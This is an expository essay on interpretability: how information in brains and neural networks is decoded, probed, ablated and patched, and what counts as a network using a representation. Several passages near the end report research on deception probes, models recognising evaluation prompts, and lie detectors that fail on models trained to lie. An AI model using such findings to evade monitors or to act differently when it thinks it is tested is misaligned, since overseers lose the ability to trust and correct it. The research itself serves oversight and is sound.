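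Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account. It starts with a family of decoders, 𝒱. Each decoder looks at *X* and assigns a probability to every possible value of *Y*. Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Let *U*𝒱(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest loss that decoders in the family can reach, and let *U*𝒱(*Y*) be the lowest they can reach without seeing *X*. The 𝒱-information from *X* to *Y* is the difference:

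*I*𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *U*𝒱(*Y*) − *U*𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

The information an encrypted file provides about its contents depends on the family of decoders considered. If the family includes every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. If it includes only decoders that run in a reasonable time and see only the encrypted file, the information is practically zero, but it rises to a million bits if they also receive the key. Baker and colleagues use the same example for brains. An encrypted file could be said to represent its contents only for those who can decrypt it, and likewise a person's retina might represent objects for that person but not for an eavesdropper with a simpler decoder.

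Suppose a small network has two units, A and B, that switch on and off at random, and the picture shows a horse exactly when one of them is on and the other is off. Together, A and B determine whether the picture shows a horse, so their mutual information with "horse" is 1 bit. But a linear decoder, which turns a weighted sum of A and B into a probability, can do no better than answer 50% every time, so the 𝒱-information for linear decoders is 0. If the next layer has a unit C that is on only when A and B are both on, the sum A + B − 2C equals 1 for horses and 0 for everything else, and a linear decoder that sees all three units can extract the whole bit.

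C depends only on A and B, so in Shannon's sense it adds no information about horses. No amount of processing can add such information, a theorem known as the data processing inequality. But processing can increase the information that a limited reader can use, and much of what a classifier's layers do is processing of this kind.

If a probe predicts "horse" better than chance on new pictures, then, sampling error aside, the layer contains at least as much information about horses as the probe extracts. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a format that this kind of probe can't read. Researchers often choose linear probes because a later unit also starts from a weighted sum of its inputs. Baker and colleagues note that in brains, a linear decoder can underestimate what a neuron could extract, because single neurons can perform nonlinear operations. It can also overestimate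 it, because each neuron connects to relatively few others, while a decoder may draw on them all. 𝒱-information describes what a reader with certain abilities could get out of a layer, whether or not the network contains such a reader.

### The experimenter as receiver

In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue that neuroscientists tend to treat the experimenter as the receiver of brain signals, when they should ask what the rest of the cortex can receive. They give the example of a thermostat whose temperature gauge sends a current to a heater. One heater might stay on for as long as the current flows, another might switch between on and off at each pulse, and a third might respond to the precise timing of the pulses. Measuring the current therefore doesn't reveal its effect on the heater, which depends on how the heater works.

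Brain imaging can give a researcher information that the brain's own cells may be unable to use. Functional MRI records changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and a typical voxel in V1 contains around 40,000 neurons. Kamitani and Tong found that some voxels respond slightly more to lines at particular angles, although researchers had assumed that voxels this large would respond equally to all angles. A linear classifier could combine these biases across V1 to tell which angle a person was looking at. De-Wit and colleagues do not dispute this result, but they point out that the classifier drew on the whole of V1. A cell in V2, the next visual area, receives input from only a small part of V1, so perhaps no cell there could combine the biases as the classifier did.

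Their more striking case is the visual maps. Neighbouring points on the retina activate neighbouring cells in V1, so an experimenter can read an object's position from where activity occurs. But it is hard to see how two cells could signal to the rest of the brain that they are side by side. Researchers can reconstruct the maps of a patient known as DF, yet she is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to one another. Another patient, AG, has qualitatively normal maps despite a massive loss of vision. So an experimenter can decode position from the brain of someone who has trouble judging it or seeing at all. Healthy brains may still use the maps, since damage elsewhere could explain both patients' impairments.

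The experimenter can also miss something that the cortex uses. Dubois and colleagues could not decode which face a subject was seeing from functional MRI of one brain area, although single neurons there fired at different rates for different faces. Neurons with different preferences were probably evenly mixed, so every voxel responded in much the same way. A failure to decode therefore reflects the combination of the signal, the recording method and the decoder.

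De-Wit and colleagues go further and deny that objective information exists. In their view, information has to be a "*difference that makes a difference to a receiver*", so a neuron's firing is not information if it never affects anything else. This definition is stricter than the mathematics requires. H and horses share 0.53 bits whether or not any later layer responds to H, because the formula needs only the joint probabilities. Their practical complaint holds under either definition, since a decoding result alone doesn't identify a receiver in the brain. They also accept that the experimenter is sometimes the right receiver, for example when doctors use a scan to check whether a patient in a coma is conscious.

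Researchers can look for a receiver in the brain by comparing a decoder's performance with the subject's behaviour. De-Wit and colleagues discuss an experiment in which classifiers could decode the shape category of an object from the lateral occipital cortex and from earlier visual areas. All the classifiers made mistakes, but only the mistakes from the lateral occipital cortex tended to match those of the people in the scanner.

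Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) extended this approach across the visual system in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*. They trained linear classifiers on activity at many locations in the brain to distinguish categories of object. Each classifier draws a boundary between two categories, and patterns of activity can lie near it or far from it. If the brain relies on a similar distinction, people should be quicker to categorise objects whose patterns lie far from the boundary. The researchers could decode category throughout the visual system, but only some locations had patterns whose distance from the boundary predicted behaviour, most strongly those towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex.

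An area's ability to predict behaviour is better evidence of use than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation. An area could predict behaviour because it receives a copy of a signal that affects behaviour through another area. V1 could also be essential to a decision without predicting it, since its output passes through several other areas first.

### What the word "code" adds

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks the trouble lies in the idea of a neural code. His paper *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) argues that this idea combines three claims. The first is correspondence, meaning that neural activity varies regularly with something in the world. The second is representation, meaning that the activity stands for that thing in the organism's own perception. The third is causality, meaning that the code is part of the chain of causes leading to behaviour. A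 typical experiment establishes only the correspondence, but calling the activity a "code" implies the other two claims.

His first argument against representation is that a neuron's response to a stimulus depends on many details of the experiment, which the experimenter knows but the response does not convey. H's researcher can treat "on" as a 90% chance of a horse because she knows that half her pictures show horses. H is in the same state when it responds to a picture from a collection with almost no horses in it.

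Brette also argues that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what it refers to. The blog post *On the notion of information in neuroscience* gives the example of a thermometer without markings. The liquid's level has as much mutual information with the temperature as it would with markings, but a person who doesn't know how the two are related can't use it. Users of Morse code agree on the code in advance, but an organism can't make such an agreement with its environment, and it has access only to its own end of the channel. Brette adds in another post, *What is computational neuroscience?*, that if something else had caused the same neural activity, the organism could not have found out from that activity alone. Brette proposes that organisms build information from the relations between their actions and their sensations.

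He objects to the causal claim because a code suggests a one-way sequence from stimulus to encoder to decoder to behaviour. In a brain, the parts constantly influence one another, and behaviour changes what the senses receive next.

In *Neural coding*, a reply to commentators, Brette (2019) describes a case where talk of codes may have misled researchers. For decades, the accepted view was that neurons in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, encode the difference in loudness between the two ears, which helps an animal locate a sound. The recorded firing rates varied with that difference just as the theory required. In 2018, Franken and colleagues found that the recordings had come from interneurons, and that the principal neurons, which send signals on to other areas, respond quite differently. The good correlation had not revealed this mistake. Brette blames the coding narrative,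 though experimenters could record from the wrong cells under any theory.

### Replies to Brette

In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) defend assigning functions to parts of the brain against Brette's argument that function belongs to the organism as a whole. They reply that biologists routinely say what organs are for, such as the heart for circulating blood, even if the goals this serves are the organism's. They also argue that a system full of loops can still consist of simple causal relations between pairs of parts, and that step-by-step models approximate such systems well. Deep learning models, for example, use discrete steps to produce handwriting, speech and robot movements.

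Brette answers with the example of three gears. Any two of them can turn together, but none can move if all three touch one another, and studying each pair would not reveal why. He makes a similar point about a car park with 10 spaces for 12 employees. An experiment would confirm that an employee who arrives earlier finds a space, but if everybody arrived earlier, two would still have no space.

Both examples show that facts about pairs of parts can be true without explaining the whole. But they don't show that parts lack functions, since each gear in a working gearbox has one. The objection is also weaker for H than for a neuron. In a simple image classifier, activity passes from input to output with no loops, so H is a step in a causal chain. A program that acts on its surroundings and then observes the result is more like the brain as Brette describes it. Barack and Jaegle explicitly confine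 their criticism to causality and don't answer Brette's argument about representation.

In *Codes, communication and cognition*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2019) agrees with Brette that nobody sits inside the head deciphering signals, but thinks it harmless to call activity along the sensory pathways a code. To show that the word does harm, Harnad argues, Brette would have to find something organisms can do that nobody could explain causally while using it. Harnad adds that Brette's preferred term, "representation", raises the same question as "code" about what is represented and to whom.

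Brette concedes that questions about noise and redundancy make sense for the eye, as they do for a telegraph, because a receptor has to turn light into an electrical signal and the optic nerve is a bottleneck through which visual signals must pass. He doubts that they make sense for categories such as trees, which may be the mind's own abstractions rather than messages from the world. He also wants to keep representations at the level of behaviour. A cat that hears a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second can look towards the source after the sound has ended. Its behaviour therefore depends on where the source is, but it doesn't follow that some particular neuron encodes the location.

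Santoro, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) sided with Brette on a narrower question, arguing in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* that thinking about codes is not enough to build an intelligent agent. The designers of the Go-playing program AlphaGo specified its goals, how it plans and how it learns, and none of this depended on neural coding. An agent's decisions also affect what it observes next, so it has no fixed set of stimuli to encode. Brette cites their commentary in his support. But a system built without thinking about codes can still develop them. Santoro and colleagues allow for this, and think it is useful to analyse a trained network's representations afterwards, whether or not these meet Brette's criteria. They also note that researchers can intervene on an artificial network much more easily than on a brain.

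Brette also objects to de-Wit and colleagues, who would make the cortex the receiver instead of the experimenter. Strictly speaking, a decoder recovers the original message, but the brain produces more activity rather than turning its activity back into angles or loudness. Likewise, a network layer that receives a signal from H computes further numbers from it and never recovers the horse. Calling the later layer a receiver can therefore mean only that it responds to H. Whether that response suits horses depends on the network, and a probe's labels don't show it.

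### Probes and control tasks

In the late 2010s, many interpretability researchers trained probes to predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from language models' activations. The probes were very accurate, but this didn't prove that the models had learned grammar, because a probe also learns from its training examples. If the activations reveal which word is present, the probe can memorise that "horse" is usually a noun.

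Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. In their control task, the probe had to predict a random tag assigned to each word in the vocabulary, so that "horse" might always have tag 17. The language model could not have learned these tags, so a probe that predicted them well had to be learning them itself. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

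They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe and a more powerful one with a hidden layer both identified parts of speech correctly about 97% of the time. However, the linear probe's selectivity was around 26 percentage points, while the more powerful probe's was under 5 because it had learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its high accuracy was therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but considerably more selective on the second.

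Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can find rather than prefer a simple one, since a weaker probe only gives a looser estimate. They also pointed out that a model's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If so, high mutual information doesn't show that the model has achieved anything. Their argument concerns the information available to a reader with unlimited abilities. Preferring a simple probe still makes sense for researchers who want to measure a different quantity, the information a limited reader could use.

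Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They arranged the training data so that certain grammatical properties, such as the tense of the main verb, could not help with the task. Probes could still recover these properties from the trained models. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. In experiments with artificial data, the models encoded a property well above chance even when it occurred in the data as random noise.

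*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* presents this result and the brain-imaging study by Grootswagers and colleagues as two demonstrations that information can be decodable from a system that doesn't use it. It also cites work by Elazar and colleagues (2021), in which a probe's accuracy did not reliably track how much a property mattered to a model's behaviour. The networks in these experiments are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages should not be taken as facts about current models. But decodability doesn't establish use in larger networks either, because they can also retain information that their task doesn't require.

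The sparse probing test is a recent counterpart to the memorising probe. It uses labelled examples to choose the best of an SAE's many thousands of entries, which is itself a way of fitting a probe to the labels. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored well above chance on this test. A good score therefore gives little reason to think the chosen entry is a unit of the network's own processing.

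Researchers now also use probes to monitor models, in which case the information is meant for the person reading the probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B to tell honest responses from deceptive ones. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. Depending on the test, a deceptive response had a 96% to 99.9% chance of scoring higher than an honest one. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the method promising but not yet a robust defence. Such a monitor only needs a signal that reliably correlates with deception, including in situations unlike those in its training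 data. It could work even if the model did not use that signal to produce its responses.

A claim about how the model itself interprets its situation needs more evidence than a correlation. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) found that linear probes on the same Llama model could separate test prompts from prompts from real use. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, and the paper suggested that such tests already appear artificial to models. The results establish that the activations differ between the two kinds of prompt in a way that a linear probe can detect. But test prompts may differ from real ones in format, length and topic, and a probe could rely on any of these. Matching the prompts on such features would make it clearer what the probe had detected, but it still wouldn't show that anyone other than the researchers used the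 information.

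## Use by the rest of the network

If the researcher set every weight leading out of H to zero, H would still carry 0.53 bits of information about horses, but the rest of the network could not use it. To find out whether the rest of the network does use H, she has to change H and see what happens later in the network.

Here, a network uses a state if the state causally affects later processing or output in a way that fits the content researchers ascribe to it. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may influence behaviour only later, through memory.

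People who say that a network uses H may be claiming more or less than this. The weakest claim is that H has some effect. Almost any unit with working connections does, and the effect may have nothing to do with horses. For example, turning H off might make the network slightly less confident about every picture, not just those of horses.

A stronger claim is that H's effect fits its content. If so, turning H off should lower the score for "horse" on pictures of horses, turning it on should raise that score on other pictures, and neither should change the score for "violin" much.

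The most specific claim is that H plays a particular role in a computation. Suppose the claim is that the network recognises zebras by combining H with a unit for stripes. Turning H on should then make the network output "zebra" for a striped sofa and "horse" for a plain one. If it output "horse" for both, the result would still be consistent with H representing horses, but the claim about its role in recognising zebras would be wrong.

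### Harding's three criteria

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas like these into tests. She divides a network at one of its layers. The upstream part turns an input into activations, and the downstream part turns the activations into an output. She also fixes a task, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The layer's activations represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if they meet three criteria:

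- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to get the property wrong for some input.

Harding offers these as components that different philosophical theories of representation can share, not as a complete theory. To meet the test for information, researchers must be able to train a probe that predicts the property on new inputs.

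Testing for use means reducing the information about the property, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the downstream part reads the property, so nobody knows which information to reduce. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for the downstream part. She considers every successful probe that could plausibly resemble it, for example every linear probe that is no larger than it needs to be. An intervention *a* on the activations *h* counts as an ablation of the property only if it leaves each such probe *g* less certain than before. With *U* for uncertainty, as earlier, this means

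*U*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *U*(*g*(*h*))

As a control, probes for all other properties must also make nearly the same predictions after the intervention as before. Otherwise the output might get worse because the intervention damaged something else.

Finally, ablating the information has to make the output worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers ablate the information about number and both probabilities become 50%, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its prediction has changed, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the result isn't evidence that it was using the information they removed.

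The test for misrepresentation makes the opposite change. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Researchers could shift the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word. A 2018 experiment came close to this test. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers used a probe to find activations associated with subject-verb agreement and improved the model's performance by modifying them. Why such a state counts as an error depends on what the state is supposed to do.

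*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task, as Harding does, makes explanations less general, since a state could represent number for one task and not for another. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success on a particular task. Harding fixes the task so that researchers can test a claim about representation without first settling whether the network's states have meaning independently of human interpretation.

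Nobody can meet the tests in full, because there are too many possible probes and too many other properties. Harding treats them as an ideal that real experiments approach. She suggests training several probes for each property and controlling for whichever properties appear in rival explanations. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, she says, it may be indeterminate which of them the network represents.

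### Removing a property

The best-known attempt to remove a decoded property is amnesic probing. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They removed each property by iterative null-space projection, which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
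3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

For a single direction *φ* of length 1, step 2 replaces *h* with *h* − (*φ*·*h*)*φ*, where *φ*·*h* is the strength of *h* along *φ*. For example, if *φ* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (3, 1), the strength is 2.6. Step 2 changes *h* to (1.44, −1.08), which has strength 0 along *φ*.

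Performance could drop just because the activations lost too much information of any kind, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives their results for the last layer before word prediction, where BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Guessing commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
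|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified where phrases start far more accurately than guessing, but removing this information did not make the model worse at predicting words. For named entities, such as people and places, the probe beat guessing by only 7 points, but removing the information lowered the model's word-prediction accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal hurt word prediction was close to zero, although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

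The random control matters most in the first row, for grammatical relations. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Removing the directions for grammatical relations cut word accuracy to 7.1%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, although random removal caused most of the same drop. Their second control also weakens that conclusion. They gave the model back the correct label for each word and retrained the final step. This restored accuracy to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also taken out other information. The result for fine parts of speech is much more convincing, since random removal left accuracy 44 points higher than targeted removal.

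If removing a feature has no effect, that result applies only to the part of the network and the conditions tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%.

Harding objects to iterative null-space projection. First, it removes only what linear probes can find. Nonlinear probes can still recover the property afterwards, and the rest of the model may be able to as well. Second, it can fail the control condition. In the example above, suppose that *φ* is the direction for horses and (1, 0) is the direction for outdoor scenes. The removal reduces the activation's strength along the outdoor direction from 3 to 1.44, so an intervention aimed at horses has also removed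 about half of the evidence that the picture was taken outdoors. Harding adds that the method is stronger than necessary, because it makes the probes as uncertain as possible, while her test requires only that they become less certain. A smaller change might leave the other properties intact. She still thinks the method gives useful, if coarse, evidence that the model uses a property.

A later method changes the property instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes how to reflect an activation across the probes' boundary. With one direction, the formula is *h* − 2(*φ*·*h*)*φ*, which turns a strength of 2.6 into −2.6. The researchers used this to make BERT treat a verb outside a relative clause as though it were inside, or the reverse. In "the skater that the officers love is happy", "love" is inside the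 clause and agrees with "officers", while "is" lies outside and agrees with "skater". If a model uses clause boundaries correctly, the reflection should therefore change which noun the verb agrees with. BERT's predictions changed in ways consistent with English grammar, which is better evidence that the feature's effect fits its content than a general loss of accuracy would be.

### Swapping states and causal abstraction

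Activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another, needs no probes. If two inputs differ only in the property of interest, the copied state should carry that difference. Harding notes that such pairs are easy to construct for simple cases, such as sentences that differ only in a pronoun, but hard to find in general. The method also depends on the network having represented the property correctly in the run that supplied the state. If it did not, patching copies the error, and researchers may draw the wrong conclusion about what the state does.

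Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses swaps to test a claim about a state's role. Researchers write a simple model of the computation, pair each of its variables with part of the network, and check whether the same swap has the same result in both.

Take a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Someone proposes that it first computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*, and that a certain group of units holds *S*. The researchers run the network on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 9. They copy the state of those units from the second run into the first, where the normal answer is 6. What should come out depends on what the units hold:

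- 12 if they hold *S*, because 9 + 3 = 12
- 9 if they hold only *x*, because 4 + 2 + 3 = 9
- 18 if they already hold the final answer
- 6 if they play no part

The researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network gives the answer that the simple model predicts, which is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. High accuracy supports the claim that the units play the role specified in the simple model, and not only that they affect the sum, because most other roles would have produced different answers.

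A network's success at addition does not guarantee that a simple model of how it adds is right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Several simple models may also be correct at once, since they can describe the same network in more or less detail. Williams and colleagues see causal abstraction as a formal version of this idea, in which descriptions at different levels serve different purposes.

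*S* may lie along directions that involve many units. In that case, researchers train a rotation of the activation space to find the directions that make the swaps work best. This makes the method more flexible, but it also means they are searching for a vehicle that will pass the test.

### Truth directions

The search for beliefs in language models shows how hard it is to establish from a successful probe that the network uses what the probe detects. Many researchers have looked for a "truth direction", a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Sharkey and colleagues call this approach concept-based, because researchers start with a human concept and then look for parts of the network that match it.

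A language model that only learns to predict the next word might still keep track of the truth, because doing so could help it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make this argument in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, in reply to critics who think a model's training goal makes the search for beliefs in it misguided. They say this objection confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans keep track of the truth about many things because it helps. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do the same.

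In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and reported high accuracy. But their data contained no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added negations in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Guessing would score about 50%. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The original probes may have detected something like a familiar pairing of words, which indicates truth only in sentences without negation.

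Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method gives a probe a statement and its negation, and the probe assigns each a probability of being true, *p*₊ and *p*₋. Training minimises

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the right-hand term is small when the probe strongly favors one of the statements. A probe that gives 0.98 and 0.02 has a loss of only 0.0004. But a probe that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement can have an equally low loss, and it would give equally confident answers about a popular myth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations.

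Marks and Tegmark, also in 2023, changed a model's activations as well as decoding them. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They then shifted the model's activations along this direction while it judged whether a statement was true. This could make the model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. The direction therefore has an effect that fits its supposed content, at least when the task is to judge truth. But they also found that the direction could differ between closely related sets of sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities.

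In 2024 *Truth is universal* offered an explanation of the failure with negations. It describes two directions, *t* and *n*. Truth shifts the activation by *t* + *n* in positive statements but by *t* − *n* in negated ones. A probe trained only on positive statements learns roughly *t* + *n*. Its response to truth in negated statements then depends on

(*t* + *n*)·(*t* − *n*) = ‖*t*‖² − ‖*n*‖²

if *t* and *n* are perpendicular. When the two are equally long, this is zero and the probe can only guess. When *n* is longer, the probe does worse than guessing, which would fit the scores below 50%. A classifier that takes both directions into account distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

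Better accuracy does not make a direction a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers decode should mostly be true on subjects where they expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and respect logic when sentences are negated or combined.
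- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

No criterion is enough by itself. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where the true claims are also the ones that scientists accept or that are easy to verify online. The probe of Burns and colleagues shows that coherence has the same weakness. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because a representation that differed for every topic would hardly help researchers find out what a model believes about a new one.

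Use is the hardest to test, because a belief can affect behaviour in many ways. True beliefs help a model whether it is informing or deceiving people, but its outputs will differ. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking at tasks where the truth of a statement matters but the model isn't asked about it. In one hypothetical example, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on the belief. This would be better evidence than Marks and Tegmark's, because a direction could control answers to true-or-false questions without affecting practical reasoning.

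Recent results are mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some language models lack a consistent truth direction and that more capable models tend to have clearer ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors in two settings. In the first, prompts gave 31 models various motives to lie, and all four detectors improved as the models became more capable. The second used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Their hidden beliefs showed in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse in this setting. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 0.82 across lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that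 current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, the detectors have not found anything uniform enough to count as a general representation of belief.

### When interventions mislead

An ablation may have no effect even though the network normally uses the state. Suppose that another unit, G, starts responding to horses whenever H is silent. Turning H off would hardly change the output, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that H did nothing. Language models do something similar, which researchers call self-repair. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Zhimin Hu and colleagues, cites experiments in which researchers ablated attention heads, the components that move information between words, and later components partly compensated. How much they compensated varied from input to input.

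Harding suggests looking at the layers in between, by translating each layer's activations into a provisional prediction of the next word and checking how the ablation changes these predictions from layer to layer. This would reveal a change even if later components repaired it. Researchers can also ablate H and G together. If the score for "horse" falls only when both are ablated, each can stand in for the other.

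Large effects can also mislead. When neuroscientists suddenly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, its song breaks down immediately, but finches with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden change apparently disrupts the circuits that receive signals from the region, so it does not isolate what the region contributes. A network could likewise fail because an intervention has pushed its activations to values that later layers do not normally receive.

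Makelov and colleagues identified a subtler problem in 2023, in experiments that patch only some directions of a layer. Suppose that H has no working connections, as at the start of this section, and that its layer has two other units, D and T. H and T are both 1 for horses and 0 for everything else. D is always 0. The network's score for "horse" is

0 × H + 2 × D + 1 × T

So the network uses T. Now the researcher patches the direction halfway between H and D, copying its value from a horse picture into a sofa picture, where all three units are 0. The direction treats H and D alike, so the patch splits H's value of 1 between them and sets each to 0.5. The score becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for a horse.

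The patch has activated a dormant pathway, though it appears to have found the network's representation of horses. The correlation came from H, which later layers ignore, and the patch had its effect through D, which never varies when the network runs normally. The researcher can discover this by patching only the part of the direction that later layers respond to. That part is D, which is 0 for both pictures, so the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real language models.

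Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations could count as illusions under it, and that the examples from real models were products of how the researchers had trained and evaluated the patches. The reply makes it harder to say which patches are misleading, but it does not change the arithmetic that makes misleading patches possible. When a successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, researchers still need further evidence that the network ordinarily controls its output through that direction.

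A more general weakness of causal abstraction is that its definition requires a map between the network's activations and the variables of the simple model, but does not limit how complicated the map may be. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any map is allowed, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

The proof relies, roughly, on the fact that different inputs usually produce different activations. A powerful enough map can therefore recover the input from an activation and assign whatever value of *S* the algorithm would have computed for that input. After a swap, the map can supply an activation from which the network happens to give the required answer. The researchers then credit the network with a computation that the map performed.

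Sutter and colleagues showed this using language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The untrained models could not do the task, but nonlinear maps still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

Like a powerful probe, the map can learn the task itself. The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do, but this assumes that networks encode their variables linearly, and the method can't test that assumption. If a network encodes *S* in a curved arrangement, a linear map will miss it. Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard argued in the same year that questions about implementation and representation are best pursued through generalisation and prediction. A map fitted to some inputs would then be justified by predicting the results of interventions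 on others. This gives researchers a reason to prefer one map to another, but it doesn't tell them in advance how complicated a map to allow.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Two proposals from 2026 try to match claims with evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi and colleagues, uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning. Observations, including probe results, support claims of association. Ablations and patches support claims about how a particular change affects some measure of behaviour, usually on average over a set of prompts. Neither is enough to support counterfactual claims, which are about what the model would have done on the same prompt under a change nobody has made.

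Researchers can rerun a prompt with one of the network's states altered, but they seldom know what the activations would have been if only the named property had been different. Joshi and colleagues therefore think most counterfactual claims cannot be verified without controlled data that fixes what the property is. Under their scheme, Marks and Tegmark's experiments support a claim about the average effect of shifting activations across the statements they tested, but do not establish that a model gave a particular answer because it believed a particular sentence.

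Hu and colleagues focus on the steps after a successful intervention. They separate causal relevance, which ablation can establish, from causal role, which requires a hypothesis about the operation a component performs. Researchers should say in advance where and when an effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which will stay the same. The zebra test for H does this on a small scale by predicting different answers for striped and plain sofas.

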